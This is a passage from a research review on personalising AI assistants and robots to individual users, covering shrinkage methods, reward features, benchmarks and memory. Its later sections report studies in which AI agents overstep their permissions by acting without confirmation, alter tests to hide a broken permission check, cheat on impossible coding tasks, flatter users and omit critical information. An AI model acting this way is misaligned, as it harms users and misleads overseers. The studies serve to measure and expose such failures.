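CODuel's losses were 23% to 26% lower than those of the version that learned from each student separately. The difference was 14% to 16% over the first quarter of the students and 27% to 31% over the last quarter, when there was more data from other students to use. CODuel also performed best when a different language model simulated the students.

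The eight profiles had little in common, and for them, shrinking estimates towards a learned average did worse than ignoring other students. Choosing the method's settings with hindsight to suit these students raised its score only from 23 to 24. CODuel did better because it also learned how preferences vary around the average. When Puech and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single type and no spread, losses rose by 30%, 9% and 12% in the three tests. A single normal distribution with a learned spread did 7% worse than the mixture on the eight profiles and about 2% better in the other two tests. Estimating the variation between people therefore mattered more than dividing them into groups. The rule for choosing pairs made little difference, with losses between 4% lower and 1% higher than when the algorithm showed the two styles that looked best.

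To test the gate, the researchers simulated users whose preferences followed no shared pattern. Without the gate, borrowing made losses 13% higher than learning each user separately. With it, the difference was within the margin of error. In a second test, which shuffled the styles separately for each tutoring student, borrowing did almost no harm even without the gate. Removing the gate made no clear difference in two of the three main tests and reduced losses by only 1.5% in the other, so the gate seems worth keeping as a safeguard.

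However, the gate compares average performance over all completed sessions. If borrowing helps most students, the gate stays open, even for a student whom borrowing harms. The tests provide little evidence about such students. Each of the eight profiles appeared 43 or 44 times, so even the least typical student shared a profile with dozens of others. CODuel scored higher for all eight profiles than a method that learned each student separately, but the gain ranged from 4 points for a student retaking the course to 23 for both an adult returning to study and a teacher preparing a class.

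The gate also depends on how well both learners predict choices, so it doesn't separate what students want from what they choose out of habit. If many students pick the answer that demands the least effort, borrowing this pattern improves prediction and helps keep the gate open. Puech and colleagues acknowledge that the style a student prefers may not be the one that helps them learn, and they did not measure learning. No real students took part. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons on behalf of the described students, and this was the only human check. The language model's choices matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time.

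### Where the starting guess comes from

Liu and Zhang argue that the standard ways of estimating individual preferences from a few choices are all forms of shrinkage, and that they differ in where the starting guess comes from. Estimating each person separately is the limiting case with no shrinkage. This makes it easier to compare CODuel with two other recent methods, Bayesian Pairwise Merging and TabPFN:

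| Method | Starting guess about a new person | Use of other people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Bayes | Usually a normal distribution | Fits the distribution to them |
| CODuel | A mixture of normal distributions | Fits the mixture to earlier users, while this improves prediction |
| Bayesian Pairwise Merging | Every quality matters equally | None |
| TabPFN | Patterns learned from synthetic data | Optional |

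*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced Bayesian Pairwise Merging, which builds a personal language model from a library of specialists. Each specialist is a copy of the same model trained to do well on one quality of the output. There are 16 specialists for writing stories, 21 for captioning images and 29 for summarising radiology reports. A user compares pairs of outputs, and the method uses a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much each quality matters to that user. It then averages the specialists' parameters, using these estimates as weights. With no comparisons, every specialist gets the same weight.

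The method therefore pulls its estimate of each person's preferences towards an even blend of qualities that the designers chose, not towards what most people want. This avoids passing the majority's habits on to a new user, but it also means the method cannot learn from other people. After 100 comparisons from each simulated user, the personal models beat the even blend in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for captions and 64% for stories.

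Shrinkage did not always help, though. Shen and colleagues also fitted the weights by maximum likelihood, which uses the same choice model without a starting guess. After 100 comparisons, simulated users preferred the shrunken version's output in only 28%, 45% and 43% of decided comparisons against the maximum-likelihood version on the three tasks. After 500, they preferred it in 44%, 45% and 46%. The shrunken weights did vary less between different samples of up to 100 of the same user's choices.

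One possible explanation is that the simulated users had strong and distinctive tastes, so a starting guess of even balance treated all of them as more average than they were. Another is that the weights with the smallest error don't necessarily produce the best merged model. Shen and colleagues note that linking the two requires a further assumption about how the specialists combine.

TabPFN, the model that Liu and Zhang applied to the yogurt data, gets its starting guess from millions of synthetic prediction problems. At prediction time it uses the recorded purchases as examples, with no further training. When the data included each shopper's identity, TabPFN correctly predicted 77.2% of the held-back purchases, compared with 74.5% for hierarchical Bayes. It was more accurate than hierarchical Bayes for shoppers with 11 to 40 purchases and less accurate for those with fewer or more.

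Liu and Zhang suggest that hierarchical Bayes fell behind in the middle range because its normal distribution distorts the estimates for atypical shoppers. Their results give this only limited support. Two versions with more flexible distributions should have reduced the distortion, but they were no more accurate, at 73.5% each. Also, five of the 98 shoppers accounted for about 91% of the overall gap in the main accuracy measure, the average log probability each method gave to the brand the shopper chose.

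For the 31 shoppers with the shortest histories, TabPFN improved when it first learned from the whole population. An earlier version predicted 49 of their 93 held-back purchases without this training and 60 with it, while hierarchical Bayes predicted 58.

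## User types, shared features and other methods for personalising to new people

With hierarchical Bayes, a robot can use correlations learned from other homes to guess where a new owner wants pans from where they keep mugs. Three other common designs also let a robot carry what it learns about one preference over to others:

| Design | What a new person supplies | What everyone shares | What the system fits to one person | Where it breaks |
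|---|---|---|---|---|
| User types | A few choices, or answers about their traits | One reward function per type | A probability for each type | People who combine preferences from several types |
| Hidden variable | A few choices | A network that turns choices into a short list of numbers, and a reward function that uses the list | The list of numbers | Careless answers, and people unlike those in the training data |
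| Shared reward features | Ten or more choices | Features that score each option | A weight for each feature | Preferences that the features leave out |

All three designs are fitted to people's choices, so habits that people share affect the shared part, and each person's own habits affect the part fitted to that person.

### User types

The simplest design groups people who make similar choices and learns a reward function for each group. Suppose that 60% of owners like open storage, with mugs by the kettle and pans on hooks, and the other 40% want both in cupboards. Each owner acts on their own preference 90% of the time. A robot that has learned this from other homes starts out 60% sure that a new owner likes open storage. When the owner leaves a mug by the kettle, its confidence rises to 93%, and a second mug raises it to 99%. The robot can then hang up the pans without having seen the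 owner put one away.

This goes wrong with an owner who wants mugs by the kettle but pans in a cupboard. Each mug by the kettle multiplies the odds of open storage by nine, and each pan in the cupboard divides them by nine. After twenty of each, the robot is back at its starting 60%. More observation will not help, because neither type describes the kitchen this owner wants. Adding types helps, but every independent yes-or-no preference doubles the number needed, so ten such preferences require 1,024 types.

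Developers can define types by what people choose or by what they are like. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, make a similar distinction between user profiles built from lasting traits and profiles built from preferences between possible responses. Li and colleagues used traits for their model of where people keep things. They trained it on simulated residents with 16 combinations of personality traits and tested it on the people they had surveyed. The model predicted the right room 60.2% of the time when it treated each person as the nearest of the 16 types, and 61.1% when it used the person's actual scores on five traits, so using types reduced accuracy only slightly in this test.

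### A hidden variable inferred from a few choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaced the list of types with a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that can vary continuously between people. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A, z)) / (exp(r(A, z)) + exp(r(B, z)))

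The method trains two neural networks together. An encoder takes several comparisons by the same person and gives a probability distribution for that person's z. A reward model takes an option and a value of z and is trained to predict the person's choices. The numbers in z have no meaning set in advance. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a standard starting guess unless the choices justify moving it, which has much the same effect as shrinkage. The only information the method needs beyond what ordinary training on pooled comparisons uses is which comparisons came from the same person.

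A new person answers a few questions, the encoder estimates z, and the reward model can be used without further training. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a survey in which a user answers two to eight questions from a known set. Because the encoder also outputs an uncertainty estimate for z, the system can pick the questions that would reduce that uncertainty most. In simulation, picking questions this way gave the same performance with half as many questions.

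Comparisons do not determine the scale of a person's rewards, and the learned rewards came out much larger for some values of z than for others. This disrupted the training of a robot that had to serve everyone. Poddar and colleagues fixed the problem by replacing each reward with the average probability that the person would choose that option over the others. This average is the Borda count again, calculated for one person instead of a whole population.

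In a simulated maze where users wanted the robot to go to different places, a model trained on everyone's choices together sent it to a location none of them wanted. The hidden variable let the robot go to the right place for each user. In a simulated kitchen, some users sorted objects by function and others by material, and the robot inferred which rule applied from where similar objects already were.

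The method also improved predictions of which chatbot answers users would prefer. With two simulated users, one who cared about helpfulness and one who cared about honesty, its accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 49.8% for a single shared model. With four users who each cared about a different quality, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. Poddar and colleagues had removed the comparisons all the users agreed on, so the shared model had little chance of doing well. The improvement would presumably be smaller across all the questions people ask a chatbot.

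### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the person's part of the model a simpler form. The reward of answer y to question x for person h is

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h = φ₁(x, y)w_h1 + … + φ_d(x, y)w_hd

Here φ is a list of the answer's scores on d features, which are the same for everyone, and w_h lists how much person h likes or dislikes each feature. This is the tidy-room formula of Fashae and colleagues, except that a neural network learns the features instead of researchers choosing them.

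The formula can describe the owner who fit neither of the two user types. If one feature is 1 when the mugs are by the kettle and another is 1 when the pans are on hooks, then with weights of 2.2 and −2.2 the formula predicts that the owner will leave mugs by the kettle 90% of the time and hang up pans 10% of the time. Describing ten such preferences takes ten weights, instead of 1,024 user types to cover every combination.

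Learning happens in two steps:

- **Training.** Many raters compare pairs of answers, and an anonymous label records who made each comparison. The program adjusts the features and every rater's weights together until they predict the choices well.
- **Adaptation.** When a new person makes some comparisons, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that cannot get stuck on a solution worse than the best one.

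A model with too few features cannot express some of the ways people differ. Adding too many can turn it into a separate model for each rater, and the features may then be of little use for anyone else.

Barreto and colleagues distinguish two easily confused tests. In one, a system predicts how a known rater will answer a new question, and it already has that rater's weights. In the other, it predicts the choices of someone who took no part in training. A household robot sold to the public needs to pass the second test. According to Barreto and colleagues, Poddar's group had tested their hidden variable only on known users, although the method can in principle handle new ones.

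### More people or more answers from each

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how a developer should divide a fixed budget of comparisons. Their result limits the gap between a model's average error on the training data and its average error in the whole population. In the notation used so far, with n people who each give m answers, the gap is at most

(1/3n) × [g + √(g² + 18gn(W/m + B))]

W is how much the error varies between one person's answers, averaged over people, and B is how much the average error varies from person to person. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ, and g = ln(2/δ). The term W/m + B has the same form as the variance in the thermostat example.

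The table applies the formula with W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and 95% confidence. These values are only for illustration.

| People | Answers from each | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 100 people, even unlimited answers barely help. With 10,000 answers in total, the limit is lowest when each comes from a different person.

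A developer should not take this advice to its extreme, though, because the formula describes how well the training data represent the population, and a single answer reveals almost nothing about the weights of the person who gave it. It seems sensible to collect enough answers from each rater to reveal their preferences, then spend the rest of the budget on new raters.

The theory also implies that personalisation is a bad idea when everyone wants the same thing. In that case, the earlier formula gives personalisation a value of zero, and a model that distinguishes between people needs more data to do as well as one that doesn't, because it has more to learn.

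### How well reward features predicted new people's choices

Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters to test the method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They defined 13 properties of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each rater either liked or disliked each property, giving 8,192 possible raters. They did not give the program these properties, so it had to learn its own features from the raters' choices.

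After ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters, the method correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Thirty comparisons were enough for it to adapt well, and further ones helped only slightly. Training on more raters improved the results, as the theory predicts.

The alternatives did worse. One learned its features from data that didn't identify who had made each choice, then fitted personal weights in the same way. It did no better than a model with no personalisation, so identifying the person seems to matter during training as well as afterwards. More complicated networks also did poorly, probably because they had too many parameters to fit from ten answers. The researchers also gave the ten comparisons to two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which did no better than chance. Both are now well behind the best models available, so the result may not hold for current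 ones.

These simulated raters suited the method because their preferences were weighted sums of features and they never made mistakes. When Barreto and colleagues tried to reproduce the hidden-variable experiment with four known users, reward features scored 61.6%, almost the same as the 61.5% that Poddar and colleagues reported. In a more realistic test, each "person" was a reward model that other developers had trained on human preferences. After the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the reward models agreed, reward features matched or beat the unpersonalised model in most cases.

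### A comparison of eight methods

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on the same three datasets. The datasets differ greatly in how much people disagree:

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement | Comparisons where at least 30% of users disagree with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users with opposing preferences | 100% | 98% |
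| Reddit TL;DR | 5 people who judged summaries | 49% | 27% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% |

The methods included a single shared model, a separate model for each user, variational preference learning and a "personalised reward model", which learns a list of numbers for each known user alongside a shared model. The personalised reward model was the most accurate on all three datasets. Separate models came second and were up to 6% less accurate.

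When users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36%. But on the summaries, the only data from real individual users, nearly all methods performed about equally well. A majority vote already matched each of these five people 81% to 87% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The large gains came from simulated users, who are perfectly consistent. Dong and colleagues think real people's consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

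Sharing information disadvantaged one unusual user in Personal-LLM, whose choices agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The single shared model failed to capture this user's preferences, the personalised reward model captured them only partly, and a separate model succeeded. The shrinkage calculation predicts this kind of loss for people far from the average.

Dong and colleagues tested methods for new users on Personal-LLM, allowing 30, 100 or 300 comparisons per user. Borrowing the model of the most similar existing user did only slightly better than using the shared model, which counts against treating each known person as a ready-made type. The best method was Group Preference Optimization, which trains on many people to predict a person's choices from a few examples. It came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on each user's full data. However, it failed to learn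 the opposing preferences in P-SOUPS, even with more training data, so its success with new users may depend on how those users differ.

Personalisation also made a reward model worse at safety and reasoning, where it had previously done well. After further training on individual users' preferences, its scores in these areas fell by up to 20% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models can recognise better answers. Scores fell after training on P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, where personalisation also improved predictions the most, but hardly changed after training on the Reddit summaries.

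This experiment retrained a whole model for each user, so the damage may be smaller for a method that changes only a few weights. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add their own features, including a measure of safety, to the learned ones. A developer could then give safety the same weight for every user, though Barreto and colleagues did not test whether this would prevent the damage.

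### Sharing a procedure for learning about people

The success of Group Preference Optimization suggests that it can help to share a way of learning about people as well as knowledge of what they like. *HYPERHARNESS* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to AI agents that keep a history of each user. An agent's harness, the code around its language model, controls which past records the agent looks up for a request and how the model should use them.

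HyperHarness has a language model read a user's history and write a small program of this kind for that user. During training, an optimiser revises the instructions for writing these programs and keeps a revision if it raises the average score across the training users. A new user then gets a program based on their history alone, without trial and error. One user had a few steady tastes, and their program searched for stored preferences whenever it had to rank recommendations. Another had varied interests, so their program picked out the topic of the request and searched for that.

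Tan and colleagues also tested on users from groups whose preferences differed from those of everyone in training. They used two language models to answer requests, Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives each model's scores, with Qwen3.5-9B first, on three benchmarks that use different scales.

| Benchmark | Best other method | HyperHarness before training | HyperHarness after training |
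|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMemv3, assistant tasks | 46.5 / 51.4 | 46.4 / 52.0 | 48.5 / 55.6 |
| Mem-PAL, choosing solutions to suit a user | 31.9 / 30.0 | 30.7 / 31.8 | 37.8 / 32.8 |
| MemoryCD, predicting reactions to home products | 33.2 / 34.9 | 34.1 / 33.8 | 32.1 / 33.9 |

Training helped the unfamiliar groups on PersonaMemv3 and Mem-PAL. Tan and colleagues say this is because the training taught general procedures, such as separating lasting preferences from passing interests, rather than the tastes of particular groups. Such procedures could work for people with quite different tastes.

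On MemoryCD, training made one model's results worse and hardly affected the other's. This benchmark also required the system to predict reactions to home products from a history of books, electronics and beauty products. Tan and colleagues suspect that the rules for finding records had become too specialised. This fits the overall pattern, but they did not test it against a system that carried over tastes instead of procedures. The training groups were also small, with 12 to 56 users.

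### Tidying robots

Robots combined shared features with personal weights years before chatbots did. In 2015 and 2016, Nichola Abdo and colleagues used collaborative filtering, the technique that shopping sites use to recommend products, to teach a robot to organise shelves. The robot recorded preferences as ratings of how well pairs of objects go together. It learned hidden features of the pairs from many people's ratings, then used a few ratings from a new person to estimate that person's weights and predict their other ratings. If people who keep tea with coffee also tend to keep pasta with rice, one rating helps to predict the other.

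TidyBot, which Jimmy Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model as the source of general knowledge shared across users. *PARAssist* (2026) describes the approach as inferring general sorting rules from text examples of a user's preferences. Given examples of where a few garments go, the language model might write a rule that shirts belong on the sofa and other clothes in the closet, which the robot can then apply to clothes that weren't in the examples. The method needs no ratings from other people, but it assumes that a person's tidying follows rules that a few sentences can express.

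Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 online workers arrange household objects in virtual pantries, fridges and other furniture, and compared some of the fridges with arrangements generated from fixed rules. The workers differed more from one another than the rule-based users did, and were also less consistent across their own arrangements. Someone may put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times and mainly want it next to the bread.

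Ramachandruni and Chernova therefore designed ContextSortLM, in which a language model lists several acceptable places for an object and then takes account of what is already on the shelves. When 108 people judged how well different methods matched a user's preferences, ContextSortLM ranked first or second for all three types of furniture.

Their data have become a benchmark called PARSEC. A method sees five arrangements by one person and predicts where that person put the objects in a sixth. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* reports the share of objects that each method placed correctly on types of furniture that were new to the benchmark's trained models:

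| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| APOLLO, a small personal model that asks a language model when unsure | 0.61 |
| The small personal model alone | 0.59 |
| ContextSortLM | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, without its usual questions to the user | 0.53 |
| TidyBot, with one randomly chosen example arrangement | 0.44 |

The small model learns each person's preferences without using data from other people, yet it did as well as ContextSortLM. Five arrangements can evidently reveal a lot about how someone organises one piece of furniture. The comparison puts TidyBot at a disadvantage because it saw only one arrangement and ignored what was already in place. The comparison also used older GPT-4 predictions for the methods that rely on a language model. Since people sometimes accept several places for an object, a perfect score is probably impossible.

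A second test included objects that the user did not want put away. The personal model recognised 56% of these, compared with 22% for ContextSortLM. For objects that did belong somewhere, the personal model found the right place 17% of the time, compared with 30% for ContextSortLM. In this test, general knowledge was more useful for guessing where things go, while personal data were more useful for learning what to leave alone. APOLLO combined the two and had the best overall score, at 0.39, but a language model simulated the users in this test.

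Li and colleagues make the balance between general and personal knowledge depend on the object. Their robot searches a home for lost items, and its guess about which room to try is

α × (guess from the resident's personality) + (1 − α) × (guess from the population)

People rated how fixed each object's place is, from 1 to 5. The weight α is 0 for ratings of 4.3 or more, 1 for ratings of 3.8 or less, and between 0 and 1 for ratings in between. An object rated 4.05 gets equal weights. Unlike the weight in shrinkage, α does not change as the robot observes the resident more.

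In simulated homes, the personality-based guess raised accuracy from 47.8% to 61.0% for the objects that move around most, and made almost no difference for those with fixed places. The mixture reduced expected search effort by 7.8% compared with using the population alone. Most of this reduction came from the personality-based guess, which alone reduced search effort by 7.3%.

However, a language model had generated the simulated residents' behaviour from their personality traits, so the test partly measures how well the robot recovered a pattern the researchers had built in. When real people compared the two guesses without knowing which was which, they chose the personality-based one only 36% of the time for objects that move around and 28% for fixed ones, excluding ties. Personality seems to be a poor substitute for watching where a resident leaves things.

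Most of these systems predict only where objects belong, but an owner may also care how the robot handles them. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, lists 37 preferences, including moving slowly, keeping away from the stove and picking things up by the handle. Tests on physical robots remain small. In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot arm made sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham while users changed their minds and made unrelated remarks. The arm used a memory of what each user had said, and followed the revised preferences in 20 of 24 steps.

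## Assistants that remember their users

The sandwich-making arm in *CarryOn* kept a memory of what each user had said, and many chatbots now personalise in the same way. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) reports that OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory of past chats in April 2025, and that Google launched a tool in March 2026 for moving memories from other assistants into its Gemini chatbot. An assistant can personalise this way without retraining. It writes a short note about the user, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. Over-fitting can occur at each of these steps.

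### How a note goes wrong

Suppose the owner of a household robot is clearing out the fridge and says, "Just throw it away, you don't have to ask." The robot writes the note "Throw things away without asking." The note was already too general when the robot wrote it, because the owner meant old leftovers and the note also covers a shoebox of letters.

An assistant can also use an accurate note in the wrong setting. *PairPref* (2026) tests for this with pairs of situations, one in which the assistant should use a remembered preference and one in which it should ignore it. A model that separates the two perfectly scores 100, while one that always or never uses the preference scores 0. On a test that only checked whether the model remembered, a model that brought up every preference everywhere would get a perfect score.

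*MemTrapBench* (2026) includes a medical example. A user had told a model that epinephrine was unsafe for one child with a rare disorder. When a different child went into anaphylactic shock after eating peanuts, the model correctly recommended epinephrine. But if the history also contained abusive criticism of that recommendation, the model avoided the drug for the second child too. On one group of tasks, accuracy was 92% without memory, 94% with harmless extra memory and 31% with memory designed to mislead, so the amount of memory did not cause the drop.

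Finally, an assistant can give an old note too much weight. In a test from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user first preferred to learn visually and then switched to reading. A later message mentioned the visual preference again, explicitly labelled as out of date. Moving such a message closer to the final question raised the share of a small Qwen model's answers that gave the old preference from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o never gave the old preference in either position.

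An assistant can give a note about its user too much weight even when the note is up to date. A user who asks for short answers presumably still wants to hear about a deadline or a dangerous side effect. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that stored preferences made assistants leave out information that users needed for a decision, usually without saying so. With neutral memory, 4% to 16% of answers missed a critical item. For three models, a note that merely described the user as anxious and not good with numbers raised that share by 7 to 12 percentage points compared with irrelevant notes.

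### Permission that spreads from small chores

In *The Memory Trap* (November 2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to see whether harmless requests could lead to harm in this way.

They write sc(H) for the situations in which an interaction H justifies a preference, and sc(m) for the situations that the resulting memory m covers. The memory is too general if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). Suppose that throwing things away without asking is right in the fridge and harmful elsewhere, and that 30% of later tasks arise elsewhere. A robot that follows its memory exactly does no harm if the memory is limited to the fridge, but does harm in 30% of those tasks if it isn't. A robot may also apply a preference beyond the situations its memory covers, so even a careful memory does not guarantee safety.

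In the first experiment, agents carried out 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent first asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and could write a note for future sessions. Each model did every chore with six versions of the reply, for a total of 120 sessions.

The agent then started a new session with a simulated task that had much higher stakes. A language model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. In 200 of these later tasks, half about coding and half about everyday life, the agent could find a reason to consult the user if it looked. In one, the agent had to apply a batch of disability assessments marked as reviewed, but one row listed a blind claimant's status as not confirmed because the request for evidence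 had arrived in a format the claimant could not read. The agent had instructions to be careful with risky or irreversible actions. Liang and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if the agent went ahead without asking.

They compared agents that had no memory, agents that had a word-for-word transcript of the chore, and agents that had their own note about it. The table shows how often each acted unsafely in the everyday tasks:

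| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The notes did about as much harm in everyday tasks as in coding ones, even though all the chores involved coding. The notes also affected checks that did not involve the user. In another 100 tasks, nobody was available to ask, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. Sonnet 4.6 skipped this check less than 1% of the time without memory. With its notes, it skipped the check in 66% of the coding tasks, although the user had only asked it to stop interrupting.

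Some of the harm came from the notes themselves. A language model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The setup may have encouraged broad notes, because it reminded the agents to keep a note that would help the user in future sessions.

However, a transcript contains only what happened, so any harm it causes must come from how the agent interprets it. Narrower notes did not help much. Notes in the lowest three of five levels of breadth still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 also wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but they still made it act unsafely more often. More careful notes would therefore probably solve only part of the problem.

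These rates do not measure how often deployed assistants cause such harm, because Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to expose the problem. Every new session also loaded the memory automatically, so the experiment did not test retrieval.

Working methods can spread in the same way as permissions. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests for correct code. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct but the code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. After ten repair sessions, Sonnet 5 with its own notes changed the test to hide the fault 82% of the time, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with transcripts.

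More capable models were not always safer. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests an agent can pass only by violating the specification, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The older Opus 4.7's rate rose by 19 percentage points. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest of the Claude models, went from 18% to 19%.

### Requests for kindness or for criticism

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a user's emotional needs in one conversation affect an assistant's judgement in later ones. In ten messages, a user described a painful event, such as losing a pet or a job, and asked for kindness instead of advice. In ten others, the user described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had missed errors, and was frustrated at having been reassured instead of corrected. The models wrote notes about these conversations, then judged the user's work in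 new sessions.

| Earlier request | Later judgement | Model | No memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Kindness | Misses an error in the user's mathematics | Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 29% |
| Kindness | Misses a fallacy in the user's argument | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 26% |
| Criticism | Finds flaws in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | 1% | 60% |
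| Criticism | Prefers the user's stronger poem | Opus 4.7 | 55% | 24% |

Notes about kindness affected how the Claude models chose between poems more than how they checked mathematics. All five models chose the user's weaker poem more often, by 26 to 35 percentage points, while four of the five missed significantly more mathematical errors. Notes about criticism had larger effects, perhaps because they were more explicit. About 92% of them contained a rule for judging the user's work, compared with 48% of the notes about kindness.

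The assistants made these errors by extending something the users did want to a setting where it no longer applied, not by mistaking habits for wants. A grieving person who asks for comfort, for example, has not asked for lenient marking. Memory also does not always make an assistant more flattering, since the notes about criticism made it unfairly harsh.

### How much sycophancy comes from personalisation

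Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found sycophancy even in models that had no personal memory of the people asking. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that each of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

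Three experiments with 2,405 people measured the effects of sycophancy. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, so an assistant may change what its user wants as well as misjudge it. Yet people rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic models more.

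If most raters share this preference for agreement, averaging their ratings will not remove it. Training on many people can therefore make an assistant sycophantic before it has any information about its user.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how personal context affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, asking 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas based on posts from the same Reddit forum, again choosing cases in which readers had blamed the poster. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human judges about 82% of the time.

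The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile a language model extracted from those conversations. The table shows how often the models were sycophantic without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of personal context.

| Model | No context | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
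| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The rates without context average 48%, close to the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found. For Gemini, the profile raised the rate from 30% to roughly 75%. The paper reports a 45% increase, but the difference is in percentage points, and the rate more than doubled.

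Not all of these increases came from knowing the user. Jain and colleagues also tested synthetic context, made by joining unrelated chatbot conversations about facts and writing tasks to match the length of each student's history. This raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Taken at face value, these results mean that a long conversation about anything would account for the whole effect of the students' own conversations on GPT 4.1 Mini, three-quarters of it on Gemini and 60% on Llama. The comparison is least reliable for Llama, because the researchers had to exclude the many contexts that made it produce gibberish.

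Conversation length probably doesn't explain the much larger effect of memory profiles, because the profiles are shorter than the conversations they summarise. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user. In the two models where they measured this effect, how well the model understood a student's personality had no significant effect on how often it agreed with the student, which supports their suspicion. A better test would be to give an assistant somebody else's profile with the same instruction. If sycophancy rose by as much, the user's own details could not be the cause.

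Knowing the user did matter for political questions. On a four-point scale, the students rated how closely explanations of policy issues matched their views. Giving the model a student's conversations made no significant difference overall, but ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately than when it had inferred nothing. An assistant may therefore need little personal information to tell people they are right, but it must know their opinions to echo them.

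### Changes of preference that users never announce

People's preferences change when they move house, fall ill or start a new job, but they rarely tell an assistant to update its notes. A late-2026 study used 27,720 items to test whether nine models detected such changes. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an article written by an AI model, summarises the results. When users said directly that a preference had changed, the models were almost always right. When an event only implied the change, the models were right between 2.2% and 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people.

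The models did worse than random guessing, which suggests that they kept following the old preference. Losing track of a long conversation did not explain the failure, and more computing time for reasoning did not solve it. Some models correctly inferred what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely to act on it than models that did not. The models therefore failed mostly because they gave the new evidence too little weight relative to the user's earlier statement.

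Presenting the same material as an ordinary conversation instead of a test raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. However, Barlark reports that the models then began to override users' explicitly stated preferences. Making an assistant quicker to notice changes in a user's preferences may also make it more likely to infer changes that have not happened.

Data from other people could help with this balance. Suppose a user has often asked for restaurants that stay open late, and then mentions that they have just had their first baby. Nothing in this user's history shows how a baby affects their evenings. If nine out of ten similar people stop wanting late dinners after having a baby, the assistant should put the chance that this user still wants them at about 10%, even if its saved note about this preference has been right fifty times. It could then ask the user whether they still want late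 dinners.

### Asking before acting and updating afterwards

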